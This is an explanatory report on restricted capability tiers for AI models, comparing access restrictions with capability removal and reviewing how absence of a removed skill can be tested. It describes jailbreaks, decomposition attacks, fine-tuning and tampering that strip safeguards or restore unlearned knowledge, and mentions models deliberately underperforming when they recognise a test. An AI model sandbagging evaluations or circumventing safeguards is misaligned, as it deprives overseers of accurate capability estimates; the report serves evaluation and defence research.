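# Restricted capability tiers for AI models and how to verify that removed capabilities are absent

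## Tiers, capabilities and the two ways to restrict them

A capability tier is a version of an AI service with a stated set of capabilities, offered to a stated group of users. Typically, the public gets a version that withholds help with certain dangerous work, such as altering viruses or writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software), and vetted users get a version that gives this help. In June 2026, for example, the AI developer Anthropic launched one underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted organisations. A tier can also rest on a model that lacks the dangerous skill altogether. The two arrangements may look alike from the outside, because a member of the public who asks for an exploit gets none either way, but they differ in what a determined person can still get out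 of the model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines a capability as a model's ability to perform a particular type of task. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also covers how competently the model does the task and under what conditions. Whether a model that produces a working exploit once in fifty tries, with an expert steering it, has the capability depends on the standard used. A claim that one tier's model can't write exploits is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level of performance.

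### Why the same skill helps both sides

Many capabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The knowledge behind vaccine manufacture overlaps with the knowledge behind biological weapons, and someone who can find the weak points of a computer network can fix them or use them to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could begin a responsible repair or an attack. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. Both would ask in the same words, and the provider normally can't see who is asking or why.

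A developer with one version for everybody must therefore choose between refusing borderline requests, which turns away legitimate users (over-refusal), and answering them, which serves some malicious users (under-refusal). Under-refusal also allows what Wybitul and others call decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a plainly harmful question into ordinary-looking ones and combines the answers. Clues in the conversation do little to distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones, since anyone can falsely claim to work in a laboratory.

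Wybitul proposes adding evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check or a biosafety certificate. The burden in biology looks small. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every pathogen-related request would affect about 0.85% of requests. The burden is probably larger in cybersecurity, because so much ordinary use of these models is programming, and OpenAI concedes that restrictions have created friction for good-faith security work.

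### How a skill gets into a model

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, and an ordinary model has no separate block of them for virology that an engineer could find and delete.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer trains the model on a vast and varied collection of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge, including the dangerous parts, at this stage.

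Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn the model into a useful assistant and teach it to decline some requests. Outsiders who have the model's parameters can fine-tune it too, because fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining.

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. Users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the provider can monitor the traffic, change the model or withdraw it. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, though most releases leave out the training data and training code. Some providers keep the parameters private but let customers fine-tune the model through an interface, which gives outsiders some control over its behavior.

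### Barriers and removal

The choice between restricting people and restricting the model is older than the current products. *Structured access* (2022) considers a developer that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical texts from the training data. This is capability removal, an attempt to make the model unable to do the task. The developer could instead leave the texts in and turn away users who want diagnoses. This is an access restriction, because the model still has the capability. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes much the same division, using "capability limitation" for removal and "behavioural alignment" for shaping the model's responses.

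Providers usually combine several access restrictions. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. For example, OpenAI trained its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects some of them. Fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of blocking it, so the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

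In user vetting, the provider checks the person instead of the text. A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the vetting into a policy on which uses deserve access and a check on who the user is. Before a customer fine-tunes a model, the provider's staff also test the customer's dataset, since the customer could otherwise train a withheld skill back in.

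*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) points out that alignment training and output filtering leave the computations behind a restricted capability encoded in the model's weights, where some prompt may still trigger them.

A developer can remove a capability by changing how the model is trained or by changing its parameters. Data filtering leaves material on a dangerous subject out of the training data, so the model never learns it. This is expensive because each differently filtered version needs its own training run. Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the subject and changes its parameters until it no longer shows the knowledge or skill. This is much cheaper, but a model can stop showing a skill without losing it. A developer can also design the model so that what it learns about a dangerous subject collects in a separate module, a group of parameters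 that the provider can switch off, as in the gradient-routed modules of Roland and colleagues.

Researchers use "forget domain" for the subject a model should lose and "retain domain" for the subjects it should keep. They usually judge removal by comparing the altered model with a filtered model, which is trained the same way but without the dangerous material. Removal has worked if the altered model is no better at the forget domain than the filtered model, and no easier to retrain in it.

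### What an attacker has to do

An attacker facing an access restriction only needs a way past it, such as a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the safeguards), a decomposition attack, or a vetted user's account. The attacker needs no data on the forbidden subject, because the model has already learned it.

If the developer has really removed the capability, the attacker must supply what is missing. The attacker can gather material on the subject and fine-tune the model on it. The recovery cost is the data, computation and money needed to reach a stated level of performance this way. The attacker can also put the material into the prompt, or let the model look it up with a search tool. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a limit of data filtering, which controls what the model has learned but doesn't prevent it from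 using a dangerous document it is given. A fact fits into a prompt more easily than a practised skill does, so this route probably matters more for tasks that depend mainly on facts.

An attempt to remove a capability can turn out to have only put a barrier in front of it. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. So few examples can hardly teach a model virology, so they more likely restore access to knowledge it already had. It therefore takes an experiment to tell whether a particular case of unlearning removed the capability. The standard one is a recovery test, in which evaluators fine-tune the restricted model under a fixed budget and see whether the capability returns.

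A provider that hosts a model can compensate for weak safeguards because every attempt to bypass them passes through its interface. It can log requests, suspend accounts and repair a classifier that has failed. It loses these options when the weights become public. Casper and colleagues note that users can then trivially disable any filter outside the model, that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside it, and that no one can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies already in circulation. The provider also can no longer vet users, because they don't need an account to run the model.

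Not every attacker needs to be skilled. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users to download, so a barrier on an open-weight model has to fail only once. The main reason to prefer removal for open-weight releases is that such a team cannot uncover a capability the model never learned. Removal can still fail, however. Casper and colleagues warn that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous.

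Theft would put a hosted model in much the same position. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would hold against the most capable attackers. Removing a capability helps only if the stolen version lacks it. If a provider keeps a full model or a virology module on its servers for vetted customers, that can be stolen too.

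### Least privilege and the four profiles

Computer security has an old rule about how much access to give. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user works with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. An accident or error then does limited damage, and if someone misuses a permission, investigators have fewer programs to check. (Their paper also contains the word "capability" in an unrelated sense, for an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use some object.)

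Under the principle of least privilege, an AI assistant for drafting contracts should have no virology capabilities. The exact list of capabilities that one version of a model should have is its capability profile. Rauba and colleagues apply least privilege to each request as well. They rewrite large tables of parameters inside the model as sums of simple components, and the provider decides how many components to use for each request. Using fewer components narrows the range of computations the model can perform, and the provider can restore the full range for the next request.

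A general model with two optional capabilities, such as virology and cybersecurity, has four possible profiles because each capability can be on or off.

| Profile | Virology | Cybersecurity | Who might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | off | off | The public |
| General and virology | on | off | Vaccine researchers at a vetted laboratory |
| General and cybersecurity | off | on | A vetted team that defends a power company's network |
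| General and both | on | on | A government institute that tests models for both dangers |

The user groups are invented, but the middle two have real counterparts. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists one verification programme for life scientists and another for security teams. Under least privilege, even the institute in the last row would use the full profile only for work that needs both subjects.

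With *k* optional capabilities there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> profiles, so ten capabilities give 1,024. Under access restrictions, a new profile is only a new rule about which safeguards apply to whom, but data filtering requires a separate training run for each profile, so the number of profiles matters much more. Removable modules are attractive because they could avoid these repeated runs, and Roland and colleagues aim to use them to get every combination from a single run.

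The table also assumes that subjects can be separated cleanly. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. The table therefore has a single column for cybersecurity, and the power company's defenders receive offensive capabilities along with defensive ones. Removing capabilities doesn't make vetting unnecessary, because someone still has to decide who may hold that profile. But everyone else would use a model that lacks these skills, so a clever prompt couldn't unlock them.

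Whether such a scheme is worthwhile depends on three factual questions. The first is whether a developer can remove a capability from a model without seriously harming its performance in the retain domain. The second is whether anyone can then show that the capability is absent. Testers have to rely on elicitation, the deliberate effort to bring out a model's best performance, and when they fail to find the capability, it may still be there because their methods were inadequate. The third is whether the restriction reduces misuse. That depends on uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the model than without it, and on whether people who are denied access can get the same help from another model.

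## What a claim of absence means and how far tests can support it

A tester can prove that a model can write exploits by getting it to produce one, but would have to rule out every possible prompt to prove that it can't. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) than particles in the known universe, so no search for a successful prompt can be exhaustive. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), established evaluation methods still can't give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks.

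*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, even if nobody has found that prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself. For example, a prompt that tests whether a model can translate French words can ask it to imitate a professional translator, but can't include a French–English dictionary.

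Testers observe what a model does in their tests, but a claim that a capability is absent means that no prompt would bring it out. If outsiders can fine-tune the model, even a correct claim of this kind is too narrow, because it doesn't cover skills that no prompt brings out but a little fine-tuning would.

### Four claims of absence

"The model can't do this" can mean at least four things, which take very different amounts of work to support.

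| Claim | What testers do | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: the model declines the request | Ask plainly | The model has the full skill, and a jailbreak reaches it |
| Prompting: no prompt found within a stated budget brings out the skill | Search for prompts with the best known methods | An untried prompt works, or a little fine-tuning does |
| Fine-tuning: retraining within a stated budget doesn't lift the skill above a stated level | Run a recovery test | More data, better examples or more computation would restore it |
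| Comparison: the skill is no easier to restore than in a filtered model | Run the same recovery test on both models | An attacker can teach the skill to either model |

The refusal claim takes little work to check. For a hosted model behind an access restriction, it may be the only claim the provider wants to make about the model itself, since the model is supposed to keep the skill for vetted users.

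The prompting and fine-tuning claims mean little unless the developer states the budget. Roland and colleagues, whose removable modules the previous section mentioned, ran their recovery tests with 512 text sequences from the removed subject, about half a million tokens. They describe this as the budget of a limited adversary, and they expect that someone with much more material or computation would recover part of the skill even from a model that had never seen the subject. Passing a test on that budget is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker with a large collection of virology papers.

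Only the comparison claim concerns whether any of the skill remains in the model. A model may answer almost exactly like a filtered model and still retain some of the skill. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small language models with 100 million parameters. They trained one model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

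They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to reproduce the same outputs. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the difference must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's parameters. They found the same pattern in an arithmetic version, where they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. These are toy subjects and tiny models, but one clear case is enough to show that models can give matching answers without having matching knowledge.

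Testing the comparison claim requires a filtered model, which means a second pretraining run. The claim is also only relative, because an altered model can match the filtered one exactly and still be dangerous if an attacker can easily teach the filtered model the skill. For example, a good programming model that had never seen some obscure programming language might well learn it from a few hundred examples. A developer who wants to say that a capability is hard to restore therefore also needs the fine-tuning claim, including how much data and compute restoring it would take.

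### What a run of failures is worth

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get a working exploit and all of them fail. If each attempt really had a chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of such a run would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

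After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be 1%. That is high if attempts take little effort, because an attacker who also makes 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. More generally, testers who fail *n* times can't exclude a success rate at which somebody else would probably succeed within *n* tries. Even a true rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>), and testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to lower the bound to 0.1%.

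A rare success is more useful to an attacker who can recognise it. A program can run thousands of exploit attempts against a test copy of the target and keep the one that works. Laboratory protocols are much harder to check, so someone who gets 1,000 of them from a model, 999 of them wrong, may have no practical way to find the good one. The same number of failures is therefore probably less reassuring in cybersecurity than in biology.

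The formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from a single population, here the prompts and settings that the testers used. Three hundred answers to the same ten prompts are weaker evidence than 300 answers to 300 different prompts, because the ten may share a flaw. A more serious problem is that attackers look outside that population for prompts the testers didn't think of, and whoever finds one can share it.

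A model might solve a task only when the prompt contains a secret password. Testers without the password could see it fail a million times and correctly calculate an upper bound of three in a million on its success rate, yet anyone with the password would still succeed almost every time. The bound applies only to prompts without the password. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that no harm was found in a trial to check how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. Similarly, an evaluation report that gives only the number of failed attempts omits the more important information, which is how thoroughly the testers searched for the capability.

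### Hiding a skill to test the testers' methods

When testers fail to find a skill, they usually can't tell whether the model lacks it or their methods missed it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by testing models with a skill they had hidden themselves. They fine-tuned each model to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters. The main tasks were writing code (3,837 problems), mathematics (12,500), explaining the mistake in a program (3,726), and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark (15,439).

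Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions was the best method for restoring the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single solution often restored most of it. MMLU took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Fine-tuning on solutions from one area of mathematics also unlocked the other areas, and fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked others even when each subject had its own password.

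The failures matter more for claims of absence:

- **Poor examples.** When the researchers used solutions from a weaker model, many of them wrong, the locked model stayed well below its hidden level however many solutions they added. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evaluation Anthropic published for Claude 3 in 2024, in which testers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
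- **Examples the model can't imitate well.** On the code-explanation task, even the reference answers never brought the model up to its full performance.
- **Examples from the wrong subject.** Fine-tuning on a subject outside the locked ones did little, because the locking itself had spread to new subjects.
- **Rewards without examples.** The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from the ones that turn out to be correct. One version ran for 50 rounds, with 640 attempted solutions per round, and trained on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding, but it did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model almost never stumbled on a correct solution to learn from.

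A tester therefore needs either good examples of the dangerous task or a model that already succeeds at it occasionally. Good examples are scarce, and some may be beyond what human experts can write. The Singapore Consensus cites research in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping with virology protocols. An evaluation that relies on demonstrations by such experts could underestimate the model, just as the weaker model's solutions did.

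A password is a simple way to lock a skill, and skills that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this concern by training very small models that were locked from the start of training instead of by later fine-tuning. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. The researchers did not try to harden their models against fine-tuning, as a developer hiding something from an auditor might. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 comparison of elicitation techniques by Hofstätter and colleagues, also used password-locked models. A failure to elicit a skill may also be misleading because the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

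*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests how small a change can bring out a skill that a model already has, using ordinary pretrained models rather than locked ones. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. These are tiny fractions of the billions of parameters in modern language models.

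This suggests a way to tell whether fine-tuning has uncovered an old skill or taught a new one. Scores before and after can't settle it, since a latent skill and an absent one can start from the same score and finish at the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model had to take from the training data on the way. Before the model learns from each example, the researchers record how surprised it was by the correct answer. If the model gave that answer a probability *q*, the surprise is −log<sub>2</sub> *q* bits, which is one bit for a guess between two equally likely options and close to zero for a confident correct prediction. They add up the surprises over one pass through the *n* examples and subtract what *n* fresh examples would cost the finished model:

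EDL = (*ℓ*<sub>1</sub> + *ℓ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *ℓ*<sub>*n*</sub>) − *n* × *L*<sub>test</sub>

Here *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the surprise at example *i*, *L*<sub>test</sub> is the finished model's average surprise on new examples, and EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a surprise of one bit per question, and end at 0.1 bits. The first model already has the skill and needs only two examples to reach 0.1 bits, so its total surprise is 2 + 998 × 0.1 = 101.8 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits. The second model has to learn the subject, and its surprise falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1, averaging 0.55. Its total is 550 bits and its EDL is 450 bits, about 250 times as much for the same improvement.

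*Bits That Count*, an experimental companion to the theory, reports a contrast of this kind in real models. Across several model families and tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension, bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out much of a model's best performance. If this carries over to removed capabilities, evaluators could report how much information it took to restore the skill, and a very small amount would be good evidence that the developer had only hidden it.

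According to the theory, if a model already has a handful of competing ways to respond, one example can be enough to show it which to use. But a model learning a new subject with many separate concepts can't generalise until it has seen them all. For 100 equally common concepts that appear at random, that takes about 520 examples on average.

Anyone who uses EDL this way needs test questions about the specific skill. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that applies to a small share of the questions adds correspondingly little to the average, so a dangerous skill that accounts for 1% of a broad biology test could return in full and hardly change the result. Part of the early improvement may also come from the model learning the answer format, so they recommend scoring only the answer. The result also depends on the training method, so two laboratories would have to use the same one to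 compare their figures.

### Does resistance to fine-tuning predict resistance to prompts?

Users of most hosted models can't fine-tune them, but Che and colleagues argue that recovery tests are still relevant when a provider keeps the weights private. A model that withstands someone who can change its parameters should also withstand someone who can only prompt it. They compare this margin of safety to that of buildings, which engineers design to carry several times the load they expect.

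They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of dual-use biology and saved eight versions of the model during each. Adding one model published by other researchers brought the total to 65. They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model's parameters or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text). Two of the tampering attacks fine-tuned the model on biology papers. They measured success by the model's score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge on which random guessing gets 25%.

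On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. As a harder check, the UK AI Security Institute then supplied its own prompt attack, whose details its staff kept from the rest of the team. The better fine-tuning attack matched or beat this prompt attack on 60 of the 65 models.

So a model that resists fine-tuning will usually resist prompts too, including some that the testers have never seen. But five of the 65 models were exceptions, about 8%, which is too many to treat the fine-tuning result as an upper bound on what prompts can elicit. The 65 models also aren't independent cases, since they all descend from one small model and many are successive versions of each other. Che and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on nine models, most of which other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests.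 Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompting, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between the two.

One Llama model in the set scored 70% on WMDP-Bio before a method called representation rerouting reduced its score to 26%, barely above guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%. Testers who used prompts alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack brought the score back to 66%. The model would therefore have passed a serious test of the prompting claim even though the fine-tuning claim was false.

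Milder tampering (deleting some of a model's parameters or fine-tuning it on harmless text) did less to restore the knowledge, but the results correlated with how well the institute's secret attack worked on each model. Adding tampering results to prompt results also modestly improved predictions of a model's worst case, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks did, so different attacks probably exploit related weaknesses. This is some reason to hope that a new attack will exploit them too, although somebody could invent one that works differently.

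A recovery test can also make a bad method look good. One of the eight methods resisted nearly all the fine-tuning attacks, but its models could barely hold a conversation, and a model that has lost most of its abilities will do badly on dangerous questions too. Evaluators therefore need to measure performance in the retain domain as well as the forget domain. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that puts attacks and defences in a common framework, scores both general usefulness and harmfulness after each attack. It covers direct fine-tuning, fine-tuning that teaches a model to obey jailbreaks, and attacks in several languages. Shared tests like this should make it harder for developers to choose only the attacks that their own defence survives.

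### Two gaps that recovery tests leave open

A recovery test measures what fine-tuning can bring out of a model's parameters. People use a larger system that also includes the contents of their prompts and often tools.

The first gap is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or let the model look it up, a limit that Tse and colleagues noted for data filtering. Comparing the model with a filtered one doesn't reveal this problem, because the filtered model can read the same documents. The comparison claim can therefore be true of a model that still gives the user the answer.

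Evaluators can give the model documents or turn on search and measure how much its performance improves. This test is worth doing, but it measures the whole service, and the result depends on which documents the evaluators choose. If the provider responds by blocking certain documents or search results, it is again relying on an access restriction.

The second gap is that a model may be able to use its general skills to rebuild a removed one. Someone who programs well, reads documentation carefully and can run a program repeatedly has much of what they need to find a flaw in it, even if they have never read a hacking tutorial, and the same is presumably true of a model. Leaving exploits out of the training data removes examples and shortcuts but not the ability to experiment. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that elicitation by fine-tuning doesn't measure what a model gains from tools or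 from scaffolding, meaning software that lets it plan, run commands and react to the results. Here too, the filtered comparison model has the same general skills, so the comparison can't reveal this gap.

This second problem is likely to be worse in cybersecurity, where the model can check on a computer within seconds whether an attempt worked, than in virology, where the feedback comes from a laboratory. It also means that test results soon go out of date. General skills improve with each generation of models, so a developer who removes the same material from the next model can't assume that the gap in its abilities will be as large.

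### Inability arguments and their weakest premises

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have written them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version for AI called an inability argument, under which a system poses no unacceptable risk because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

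*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for hacking, which requires that the model be unable to hack "even absent any safeguards". A developer whose model can hack but has refusals and classifiers around it must instead make what the paper calls a control argument, about how well those safeguards work. Capability removal can be seen as an attempt to make the inability argument available again for at least one tier when the full model would fail it.

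The argument runs from a broad claim down to test results:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This covers conventional attacks and novel ones, which need separate support.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, the model would help a technical non-expert break into critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer starts with the easiest harmful scenarios, on the assumption that a model which can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
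3. The developer replaces each scenario with proxy tasks that testers can score. For hacking these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Measurements of how people at different skill levels perform set the thresholds.
4. The model stays below the thresholds, whether it works alone, with hints from an evaluator, or as a human's assistant.
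5. The tests brought out everything the model could do that matters for the scenario.

Goemans and colleagues list ways each step can fail, which they call defeaters. The last step seems weakest. They divide the possible causes of underestimation into inadequate effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the model, and they assume without evidence that there are no other important causes. Whether the testers' effort was adequate is also hard to judge, because attackers have reasons to keep their best techniques secret, and a state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that would make better training examples than any the testers have. Better examples could matter a lot, since in the experiments with password-locked models, good examples unlocked skills that poor ones left largely hidden.

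The proxy tasks are the next most doubtful part. A developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to choose exercises that the model does badly on, and separate exercises may miss what the model can do when it combines skills. Goemans and colleagues also assume without evidence that they have identified every aspect of the proxy tasks that needs checking. The plan to begin with the easiest scenarios also seems shaky, because AI abilities are uneven by human standards. A model may fail at a task an apprentice finds easy but manage one the apprentice can't do.

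Developers cannot test for novel attacks, because nobody knows what they would look like. The template relies on the developer to watch for them after release and withdraw the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could come too quickly for the developer to respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

These doubts add up. The template treats every premise as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. If an argument needed ten independent premises and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%. Conservative thresholds help, because a score far below the danger line leaves much more room for errors in the tests than a score just under it.

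Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to the whole approach from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. They argue that AI safety cases of this type call a system safe because the developer couldn't find anything wrong with it shortly before release. Aircraft engineers instead point to design decisions that make failure unlikely, and test flights are one of many parts of their case. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same over the whole life of a system, for example by changing how a model is pretrained to limit its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

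The objection seems right, and it affects the choice between removal methods. If a developer can show that it kept virology papers out of the training data, there is reason to expect the capability to be missing before anyone runs a test, and a failed attempt to restore it then confirms something already likely. A developer who trained on the papers and applied unlearning afterwards has no such reason and must rely almost entirely on tests. In both cases the argument covers only the version that was tested, so someone must also check that the provider serves that version. How strongly filtering supports a claim of absence depends on how completely it keeps a subject out of the model and on the resources an attacker would need to restore it.

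## Training experiments: leaving the dangerous material out

Developers have to filter training data before pretraining, when it consists of hundreds of millions of unlabelled documents. Several developers of commercial models have mentioned doing this, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it or how they checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues ran the experiment openly, training models from scratch with and without the removed text.

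### From a definition to a training set

The first step is to define the forget domain. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio, whose makers had gathered 24,453 papers on dual-use biology. These papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. A large language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of them, and the researchers then discarded terms common throughout biology, leaving 6,178.

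A program first searches every document for the terms on the list, which takes little compute. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training set, as about 92% did. The rest can go to a classifier, here a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates how likely a flagged document is to belong to the forget domain, so it can clear a page about flu vaccination that happens to contain two of the terms. The developer then drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at about 1% because they would rather lose harmless documents than keep dangerous ones.

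Dropping documents leaves less science in the training set, which could weaken a model for reasons unrelated to dangerous knowledge. In one version, the researchers therefore filled the gap with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens.

Building and running the whole filter took between 0.61% and 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as one training run. Filtering used a larger share of chip time, about 18%, presumably because the chips were idle for much of the filtering run. It occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training a model. The developer can reuse the filtered text for later models.

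### What mistakes cost

The model loses a little ordinary knowledge when the filter removes a harmless document, and it trains on any dangerous document the filter misses. In a test on mixed documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous, so a developer who relied on the list alone would discard more harmless text than dangerous text. This had little effect on general performance, which fell by about half a percentage point. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may still have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect. A virologist would be more likely to notice these effects than the average user.

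Missed documents can do more harm. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, corrupted the labels of an accurate filter and trained models on the results. Even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, while further errors made little difference to a filter that was already poor. They found that lowering the threshold to remove far more text partly remedied the problem. A sufficiently large model can still learn the retain domain from what is left, but performance suffers overall.

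A classifier's test score does not reliably predict how well it will work as a filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares six ways to detect material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model following written instructions did best on the test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. (F1 combines the share of dangerous documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are dangerous, and a perfect filter scores 1.) Yet a language model trained on data filtered by both models in sequence did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents in the test.

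Chen and colleagues settled on the small classifier alone. Filtering with it reduced accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities. Guessing gets 25%, so filtering removed (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25), or a third, of the model's accuracy above chance. This is modest evidence, because the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing and kept two thirds of that margin after filtering. They left open whether fine-tuning could restore the lost accuracy.

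### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters and more knowledge to lose. The researchers tested them on versions of WMDP-Bio with some shortcuts removed, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. One version drops the 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, leaving 868. Another hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

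| Training data | Stricter multiple choice | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Filtered by keyword list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

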